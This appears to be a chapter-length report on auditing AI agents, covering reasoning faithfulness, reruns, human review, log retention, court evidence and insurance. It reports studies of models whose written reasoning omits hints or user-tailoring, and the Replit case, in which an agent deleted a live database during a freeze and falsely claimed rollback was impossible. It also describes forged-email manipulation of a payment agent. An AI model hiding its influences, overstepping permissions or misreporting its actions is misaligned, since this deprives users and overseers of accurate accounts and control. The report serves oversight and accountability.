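In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, in a study described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and added one of six kinds of hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so an auditor shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty.

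Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention, and the hosted model may have changed since the first study. A second scoring method raised the average across the 12 models from 70% to 83%. Because the rates vary this much, a published rate is weak evidence about a particular company's agent.

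Young also ran a keyword search, which found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A deployer that keeps the agent's closing message but deletes the reasoning therefore discards the better source.

Newer models still leave influences on their answers out of their reasoning, especially when the influence comes through a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. It asked them for views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included material that revealed the user's politics, either in the user's message or in something a tool returned, such as an email. It counted how often the answer followed the user's politics with no record of that choice in the reasoning. This was more common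 with tools on all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

An instruction to name every source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. A second AI model reading the transcripts could tell tailored answers from untailored ones about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the material came through a tool, letting the second model read the reasoning as well made no detectable difference.

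These questions were about opinions, not invoices, but agents get most of their information through tools, which is how the parts distributor's agent read the forged email.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer, though models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on one. If an agent works out an insurance payout over ten lines of arithmetic, those lines probably did produce the figure, and anyone can redo the sums. Its sentence about why a stain looks old is weaker evidence, because the agent may not have needed to write it to reach that judgment. Leaving a factor out of the text is even weaker evidence that the agent ignored it. If the reasoning mentions the homeowner's address, the insurer has to explain why, but the address may have affected the decision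 even if the reasoning never mentions it.

### The Replit incident

An agent's account can be wrong about plain facts as well as reasons. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

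When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked, and that he couldn't restore the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually. Either way, the agent was wrong, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed.

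He had outside evidence to check. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as reversing database changes. The guide referred to the development environment, so it didn't show what would happen to a live database, but it was a good reason to try one.

The agent's account of the deletion deserves no more trust than its advice. The model wrote "panicked" afterwards, in answer to a question, and that isn't evidence of what happened inside it when it ran the commands. Lemkin could confirm the deletion by looking at the database, but he had no similar way to check why the agent did it. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. Replit's response included automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects the data whatever an agent writes about itself.

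### Running the case again

An agent might make a different decision when an auditor reruns the same case. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely word, so identical requests should get identical answers.

Running a model again on the same input often doesn't give the same output, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A model's server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of such sums. When two words are almost equally likely,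 the tiny difference that results can change which one the model picks.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect by sending one model the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the test used software that fixes the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers matched.

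That software slows the model, by about 34% on average in the tests reported in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). It also has to run on the server that hosts the model, so a bank that rents a model over the internet can't install it.

For an agent, one different word can lead to a different tool call. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development at temperature zero, 11.5% of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to the next. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The newest models may be more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer tasks, and on 48 of them the model earned full credit in either all five runs or none.

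An agent can reach the same decision through different actions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on invented compliance and data-quality cases. In the data-quality task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, involving a trade with a negative price, the agent quarantined the record in every run but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss this difference in alerts.

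Agreement also depends on how many times the auditor reruns the agent. If an agent would deny a claim in 90% of runs, three runs all produce the same decision 73% of the time, and eight runs only 43% of the time. A report that "the decision repeated" therefore means little without the number of runs.

Re-runs are most useful for testing a reason. The insurer could run the homeowner's claim 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the staining edited out of the photographs. If the agent denies the claim in 18 of the first set and two of the second, the staining affects its decision. A single run of each could mislead, since the agent sometimes gives different answers to the same claim. The insurer could test the address in the same way.

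#### What is left a year later

These tests get harder with time. A provider may retire the model, so that customers can no longer run it, or update it without changing its name. Web pages change too, and a thief has good reason to remove the hidden text once the money arrives. If the agent searches the live web again and gets a different result, the cause may be a change in the page rather than in the agent.

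Saved tool results solve part of this. But if the agent asks a new question during the re-run, no saved answer exists, and the reviewer has to decide in advance how to handle that. What a reviewer can do depends on what the deployer kept:

| Saved at the time | What a reviewer can do a year later |
|---|---|
| The agent's closing message | Read what the agent claimed |
| Every tool call, with its inputs and results | See what the agent read and did, and check it against the rules without running the model |
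| Also the instructions, the settings and a pinned model version (a fixed release) that the provider still offers | Estimate how often the agent repeats the decision, and change one fact at a time |
| Also the deployer's own copy of the model, with software and hardware that give identical results | Reproduce the exact output |

The records also need to be organized. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an AI auditor looked for evidence in 44 records of agents that develop trading strategies. It found all the evidence and could replay all 44 decisions when the files were linked by stage of work, but found only 43% of the evidence and could replay none of the decisions when the same files were unlinked. The replays used the model's saved proposal and reran only the checks around it, so the model didn't have to produce the same proposal again.

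Settings in a log can be wrong as well. In Khatchadourian's study, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent that setting to Anthropic. The software also filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't read the model's answer. The logs didn't mark these defaults, so an auditor could mistake one for the model's decision and look for the model's reasons.

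### What an approval proves

An approval record doesn't show whether the manager examined the action, but her workload is often a first indication of whether she had time to. A manager who handles 400 approvals in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each on average, or 63 if she takes an hour off. That may be enough to compare an invoice with a purchase order, but it is far too little to read a medical file. Cigna's doctors averaged even less with PxDx, at 1.2 seconds per case.

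The average also doesn't show how she spends her time. She might spend ten seconds on each of 380 routine payments and nearly 21 minutes on each of the 20 unusual ones, which could be sensible. Or she might click through all 400 in the last hour of the day.

#### Experiments on reviewers

People who review automated work tend to rely on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI system's labels. Participants corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

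Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent and planted errors that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28% of these errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. In 79% of the cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners caught 17% of the errors and advanced programmers caught 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

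Seeing a failure made participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the result suggests that the effect of warning staff after an incident may not last.

The evidence on experts is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. A claims adjuster who must defend her decision may do better than a student in a laboratory, at least when she has time to review the case.

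The approval screen also matters. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that prompts often show a command but not what it will do. If the distributor's manager had seen only "Pay invoice 2217, $48,200", she would have had no reason to refuse. A useful screen would have shown that the supplier's account had changed three weeks earlier because of an email. Adding the agent's reasoning may not help much, since several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip it.

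#### Measuring whether a review was real

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for drug trials, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. A deployer has three main measurements, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

**Review time** can show that an approval came too quickly for a real review, but it can't prove that a review took place, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is away.

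**The override rate** is the share of the agent's actions that reviewers reject or change. If 2% of the agent's payments are wrong, a reviewer with 400 a day should reject about eight, and one who rejects none is missing them. But if nobody knows the agent's error rate, a low override rate could mean a good agent or a careless reviewer. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that as people repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and their requests for changes fell by half. The reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or the code may have improved. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of queues than careful reading.

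**Seeded errors** give the best evidence of how well a reviewer catches mistakes. The deployer plants known errors among the real cases, blocks them from taking effect, and counts how many the reviewer catches. Suppose she catches 30 of 50 planted errors in a month, or 60%, and also catches 12 real errors. If real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were about 20 real errors and she missed about eight. Fifty is a small sample, so her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, as when the test uses misplaced decimal points but the real errors include forged emails from a thief who studied the supplier.

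Reviewers would have more time for each case if they saw fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that approval of every action is already under strain, and cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. If 40 of the 400 payments went to the reviewer, each could get 12 minutes. The rule that picks the 40 then matters as much as the reviewer. The distributor's agent might not have flagged the changed account as uncertain, so ordinary software should send every such change to a person. The same document reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks that wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. A reviewer therefore needs to see the original email, not only the agent's summary.

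### Justifying the action by rules and documents

A deployer often doesn't have to explain why an agent acted if it can show that the action was right. An auditor checking a clerk's payment looks for the purchase order, the delivery note and the approval, without asking what the clerk was thinking. She can check an agent's payment the same way, whatever went on inside the model.

This works best when ordinary software applies the rules before the action. Ren and colleagues describe a design in which the agent can only propose a transaction. Fixed software checks the agent's identity, the mandate, the version of the policy and the approvals, and then issues a permit for that transaction alone. In a small test with 36 unauthorised requests, an agent acting directly accepted all of them, and one with the rules in its instructions accepted 20. The design with separate software accepted none,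 and accepted all eight legitimate requests. The saved permit is also better evidence than an explanation, because an auditor can repeat the checks and get the same answer.

For decisions that need judgement, the deployer can require the agent to cite a source for every statement. A denial letter to the homeowner would cite the policy clause and the photographs that show old staining, and an adjuster could look at both and disagree. Someone has to check that the sources support the statements, since AI models that prepared accounts in one benchmark often cited the wrong documents. Rules can't settle every decision. Young notes that researchers can make reasoning checkable by turning it into computer code, but that this doesn't work for open-ended questions. Whether a stain is three months old is closer to an open-ended question than whether an invoice is under $50,000.

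Some disputes are about the agent's reason for acting. Suppose the agent sends 30% of claims from one district for close inspection and 10% from everywhere else. Every denial might cite a valid clause and a clear photograph, while homeowners in other districts with the same stains get paid because nobody inspected their claims closely. The file on any single claim would seem sound. To find the problem, the insurer has to compare inspection rates across thousands of claims, then re-run a sample with the addresses swapped.

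## Disputes and losses: evidence in court and insurance cover

Few people examine an agent's records closely until someone has lost money and wants it back. On 20 April, the supplier asks the parts distributor for its $48,200, and the distributor discovers that its agent paid a thief. The supplier may sue the distributor, the distributor may sue the agent's provider, and the distributor's insurer may refuse to pay. All three disputes depend on much the same logs, which may no longer exist.

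### Keeping the logs

In an American federal court, a party must start preserving evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. For the distributor, that duty probably starts on 20 April. From then on, it has to switch off automatic deletion for anything relevant, including the agent's logs, the forged email and the edit history of the supplier file.

If the distributor deletes its agent's inputs after 30 days, the forged email is gone by 20 April, when the supplier asks its question. The inputs for the 30 March payment are deleted on 29 April, nine days after the question. The distributor can probably excuse losing the email but not the payment inputs, which it still had when the supplier asked. Some records expire even sooner. Robinson (2026) reports in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* that sign-in and audit logs for agents with Microsoft's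 new agent identities last seven to 30 days unless the customer sends them elsewhere. With a seven-day limit, the sign-in record for the payment would be gone two weeks before the supplier asked.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when a party loses electronic evidence. The judge works through five questions:

1. Should the party have kept the information because it expected a lawsuit?
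2. Did it fail to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is the information really gone, or can another source replace it? The email company may still have a copy of the forged message.
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the judge may order what is needed to cure the harm, such as letting the supplier tell the jury about the missing log.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, or end the case.

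Carelessness alone therefore can't bring the heaviest penalties. Suppose the distributor's agent, under a standing instruction to keep the mailbox tidy, deletes the forged email on 25 April. The rule concerns the party's intent, and software has none in law. If no employee wanted the email gone, the judge could probably only cure the harm to the supplier. The distributor would be in a worse position if an employee knew about the dispute and let the agent keep deleting emails.

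The rule penalises a company that had a log and lost it, but it doesn't require anyone to create one. A distributor whose agent never recorded changes to bank details would therefore not be penalised under the rule, though it may lose the case for lack of proof.

Federal prosecutors have begun to ask about that gap. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how they should judge the compliance programmes of companies that use AI, which the department now calls "Super Intelligence". According to Robinson (2026), prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and what the system did, whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

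The memo singles out zero data retention, where the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs. Companies often choose it for good privacy reasons, but prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks. A company that keeps its own copy of what its payment agent read and did should be able to show that it was. The guidance creates no new legal duties, and the department says it won't act as a "general regulator" of AI, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

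The provider's records are harder to secure. The distributor must preserve records it controls, which may include logs that its contract entitles it to collect. For other records, it can ask the provider by letter to keep them and later demand them by subpoena. Courts can override a provider's deletion schedule, at least when the provider is a party to the case. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that lasted until September.

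### Getting a log admitted

A log that has been preserved must still satisfy the rules of evidence to be admitted in court. The party offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they claim it is. The standard is low, because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the log genuine.

Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a record by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can do this in a written certificate instead of testifying in court, if the other side gets notice and a chance to object. For the distributor's log, an engineer might explain how the software records each tool call, where its clock gets the time and how the company tested it. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for a copy of data, usually based on hashes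 that match the original's.

Federal judges seldom write about Rule 901(b)(9). A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found only 19 opinions on authentication under it between January 2020 and April 2026. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of them. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned a simpler method, the testimony of a witness who knows about the item.

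A court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the accuracy of the system. A court in New York found that a certificate for spreadsheets of encrypted messages did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A court could find the same problems with an engineer's certificate that says only that the logs are the company's own.

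The next obstacle is hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. The federal rules define the maker of a statement as a person, so an automatic entry such as "09:00, paid $48,200 to account 9026" generally isn't hearsay, but a clerk's note that she telephoned the supplier is. A court can still admit the note as a business record if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the call, as a regular practice of the business, and the other side doesn't show that it is untrustworthy.

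An agent's log often mixes records of what the agent did with claims it took from other people. Suppose a distributor's agent wrote "supplier confirmed new bank details" after reading an email forged by a thief. The entry is good evidence that the agent processed the email, but no evidence that the supplier confirmed anything, because that claim came from the thief. If the distributor's lawyers later ask the agent why it changed the account, its answer is even weaker evidence because it was produced for the dispute. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because the railway had prepared it mainly for litigation.

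The supplier can more easily use the same log as evidence. Courts usually admit even the parts that people wrote, because a company can't object on hearsay grounds when its opponent offers statements the company's employees made about their work.

### Proposed Rule 707

Authentication establishes where a record came from. That is enough for a record of a payment, but not for a judgement that a court would normally hear from an expert. An engineer can certify that an insurer's agent wrote "this staining is at least three months old", but that doesn't show that the agent can date stains reliably.

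A human expert would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied, and also covers an expert's use of AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt describes a gap in the rules for witnesses who aren't experts. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

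Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standard for expert testimony to the AI's output. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. It covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments, and most commenters thought the term too broad. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a revised version limited to AI. The revised rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as good validation studies.

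Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would look at which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". An insurer that had saved the photographs, instructions and model version would therefore be better placed than one that had saved only the conclusion.

Rule 707 wouldn't apply to most of an agent's log, because entries about payments and approvals aren't expert opinions. Whether it applies would also depend on what the evidence is offered to prove. The rule would apply if the insurer offered the agent's conclusion about the staining to prove that the pipe leaked for months. It probably wouldn't apply if the homeowner offered the same conclusion to show how carelessly the insurer decided her claim, because she wouldn't be offering it as true.

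It is doubtful that the rule will ever take effect. The committee chose not to advance it in May 2026, and the body above it agreed in June, according to Proskauer. The rule could now take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* shows that the October symposium was to consider whether any rule was needed. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

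Some commenters on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 said there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts already face AI evidence, especially in criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may reveal how big the problem is. Waiting is reasonable for disputes between companies that both have lawyers and experts, but a defendant without an expert may never discover that the AI evidence against him was bad.

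The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party who claimed that an item was fabricated by AI would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. If the distributor produced a recording of a call-back that the supplier said never took place, the supplier's phone records might be enough to meet the first requirement.

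### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Once a log is in evidence, a court has to decide how far to trust it. England's experience with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, shows what can go wrong. From 1999, Horizon reported shortfalls in local branches' accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches, hundreds of whom were innocent. Biles, in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence*, reports more than 700 prosecutions linked to the system's failures.

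English law made the Horizon prosecutions easier to bring. A 1984 statute required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they used its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. Mason (2025) notes in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the presumption is rebuttable. To rebut it, though, a branch manager needed the system's error records, which were held by the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon.

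Civil courts made similar mistakes. In 2005, the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, for a shortfall of about £26,000. He said Horizon had caused it. In 2007, the judge held that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them, and he couldn't. He also had to pay £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

In 2019, in a case brought by hundreds of branch managers, the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Convictions based on Capture, an earlier Post Office system, are now also disputed. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group sees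 a "clear case" that they are unsafe.

A system can work well nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose accounting software shows a false shortfall at 1% of 10,000 branches in a year, and 20 managers do steal. The software then reports 120 shortfalls, of which 100 are false. If a court convicted every manager whose branch showed a shortfall, five in six of those convicted would be innocent.

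In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption in England and Wales. Sarah Sackman, a justice minister, summarised the current rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. The consultation closed that April and did not itself change the law. It covered only criminal cases, so a reform on those lines wouldn't help defendants in civil cases like Lee Castleton's.

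Not all critics want to return to the 1984 rule. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Mason proposed that the party relying on a computer first hand over its records of known faults, audits and software changes. That party would have to prove the system reliable only if those records, or other evidence, raised a doubt. One argument against reform is the amount of digital evidence in ordinary cases. EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’* says the review could lead to one of the biggest changes in prosecutors' duties in a generation, and if every phone record needed an expert, many simple trials would stall.

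The two-stage proposal suits AI agents because it adds little work when nothing is wrong. In the $48,200 case, the supplier would ask for the agent's change history, its known errors and any earlier payments to wrong accounts. A presumption that the agent worked properly would be hard to justify anyway, because an agent can treat the same invoice differently on two runs.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

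The EU has gone further for people harmed by defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update can make software count as new.

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks an AI agent to free up space on her computer, and it deletes her family photographs. She has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her in stages:

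- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the provider fails to disclose the evidence. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.
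- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- If the technology is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulty, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The provider can rebut each presumption. The last one matters most when logs have expired, because a provider can disclose only what it still has. A provider that deletes all its logs after a week may avoid the penalty for withholding evidence, but it also has little left to rebut the claimant's case.

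Only individuals can claim under these rules, so the distributor couldn't use them even if its loss weren't financial. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes aren't covered. The directive's preamble also excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from one of these kinds of damage. If the woman's agent had sent €3,000 to a thief instead of deleting her photographs, she too would have to rely on payment law, her contract or national rules on negligence.

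The directive excludes purely financial loss because its purpose is to compensate people for unsafe products, and member states already have other law for bad bargains and lost money. But most of the damage that payment, claims and accounting agents cause is financial, so the EU's most generous rules on proof will rarely apply to them.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Some disputes depend on what a party knew. If a seller makes an obvious pricing mistake and the buyer knows it, a court may cancel the sale. When two programs made the deal, the court has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

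Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. When the program couldn't find enough market prices, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. On 19 April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside prices. Quoine's system then forced some customers to buy ether, and B2C2's program sold it to them at the fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

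The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. The majority reasoned that B2C2's program had no knowledge of its own because it was deterministic, always doing the same thing with the same input. They therefore looked at what Boonen knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price as a precaution, without knowing that anyone would trade at it by mistake. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

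The majority's test works poorly for an agent built on a language model. Nobody at the deployer chooses the price in advance, and the provider's engineers know nothing about the sale. Suppose an airline lists a $1,200 flight for $12 by mistake, and a customer's agent buys it while she is asleep. Under a strict reading of *Quoine*, the airline has to honour the price because nobody on her side knew of the mistake.

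The log could complicate that answer. If the agent wrote "this is almost certainly a pricing error" before buying, the airline would argue that the customer should bear the consequences of what her agent had worked out. The written reasoning isn't dependable evidence of why a model acted, but it would show that there was a warning software or a person could have caught. Mance's approach is easier to apply here because it doesn't require a court to find a mind behind the purchase. The ruling doesn't bind courts outside Singapore, so they could choose either approach.

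### Which policy might pay the $48,200

The distributor may care more about whether its insurance will pay than about who was at fault. The policyholder has to prove that the policy covers the loss, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the exclusion has an exception, the policyholder usually has to prove that the exception applies.

The table shows how common types of American business policy might respond. Wording varies a good deal between insurers.

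| Policy | What it mainly covers | Likely response to the $48,200 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial crime | Theft, computer fraud and sometimes payments to impostors | The best chance, subject to the wording on employees and call-backs |
| Cyber | Hacking and data breaches, sometimes with payment fraud | Possible, often with a low limit |
| General liability | Claims against the company for injury or damage to physical property | None |
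| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against managers | None, unless someone sues them over it |
| The provider's errors and omissions policy | Claims that the provider's product or service failed | Payment only if the distributor has a good claim against the provider |

American courts have disagreed about whether crime policies cover payments to fraudsters, even when people rather than AI agents made the payments. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a manufacturer paid about $834,000 to a thief who had emailed new bank details in a supplier's name. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer's computer fraud cover applied. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), another appeals court rejected a claim of about $2.4 million on similar facts. It considered the email incidental because employees had investigated the request and then chosen to pay genuine invoices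 into the wrong account.

Using an agent may strengthen a claim for computer fraud but weaken one for impostor fraud. If the agent reads the forged email and changes the account by itself, no employee's decision comes between the fraud and the loss, which makes *Apache* easier to distinguish. But many policies cover impostor fraud separately and pay only if an employee relied on the false instruction in good faith, and an insurer could fairly argue that software isn't an employee.

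Consent can also limit cover. In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis* (2021), a company lost more than $1 million but received just $100,000, under its policy's impostor clause. The main cover applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent, and its employees had approved the payments. The distributor could argue that no human knew the money was going to a new account, but its insurer would answer that the distributor had authorized the agent to pay.

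The missing call-back could defeat the claim. Some policies cover impostor fraud only if the company first verified the new details, and the distributor would have to prove that it did. Others exclude payments made without verification, and the insurer would have to prove that there was none. Who has to prove this may decide the claim if the log is missing, but it hardly matters if the log is complete, because the log shows that nobody called.

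The distributor's statements in its insurance application also matter. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because International Control Services, the policyholder, had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its systems. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. If the distributor's application stated that it telephones suppliers before changing their bank details, the insurer will ask whether the agent made those calls.

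Crime policies often require a sworn account of the loss within 120 days of its discovery, which for the distributor means by 18 August. If the insurer pays, it can usually take over the distributor's claim against the provider. The insurer is then bound by any limit in the contract between the distributor and the provider, and many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees.

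### AI exclusions

Some insurers have started to exclude losses involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. The exclusions wouldn't affect the distributor's claim, because general liability insurance wouldn't have covered the stolen money.

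W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and similar liability policies. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, it could exclude a claim against an accounting firm because a client's software had used AI to sort receipts. Courts generally read unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour, but that may not help here because this exclusion is broad rather than unclear.

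Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI. One faulty model can cause thousands of losses on the same day, and insurers rely on most customers not claiming at once. Policies that don't mention AI also expose insurers to risks they never priced. But ordinary office software now uses AI, so an exclusion for any use of it might remove most of the cover customers thought they had.

The insurer would have to prove that AI was involved, and the agent's own log may be its best evidence. A company that keeps careful records of its agent's decisions could therefore find it harder to claim than one that can't tell whether a person or an agent made the mistake. The company with poor records still has to prove its loss, but an insurer that wants customers to keep good logs should avoid penalizing them for doing so.

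### Cover for agents' mistakes

Other insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from underperforming AI. Armilla first assesses how well a system works, and the policy pays out if the system later does substantially worse. Armilla's chief executive gave the Financial Times the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%.

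That design suits gradual decline better than a single expensive mistake. Suppose the assessment found that the distributor's agent gets 1% of its actions wrong. In its next 1,000 actions it makes eight errors, slightly fewer than the ten expected, but one of them sends $48,200 to a thief. A policy that pays only for a drop in performance wouldn't cover the loss.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines insurance with a standard called AIUC-1. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It includes controls for unsafe tool calls and for logging what an agent does. To be certified, a company needs an independent audit and technical tests of its agent, repeated at least every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance based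 on its certification.

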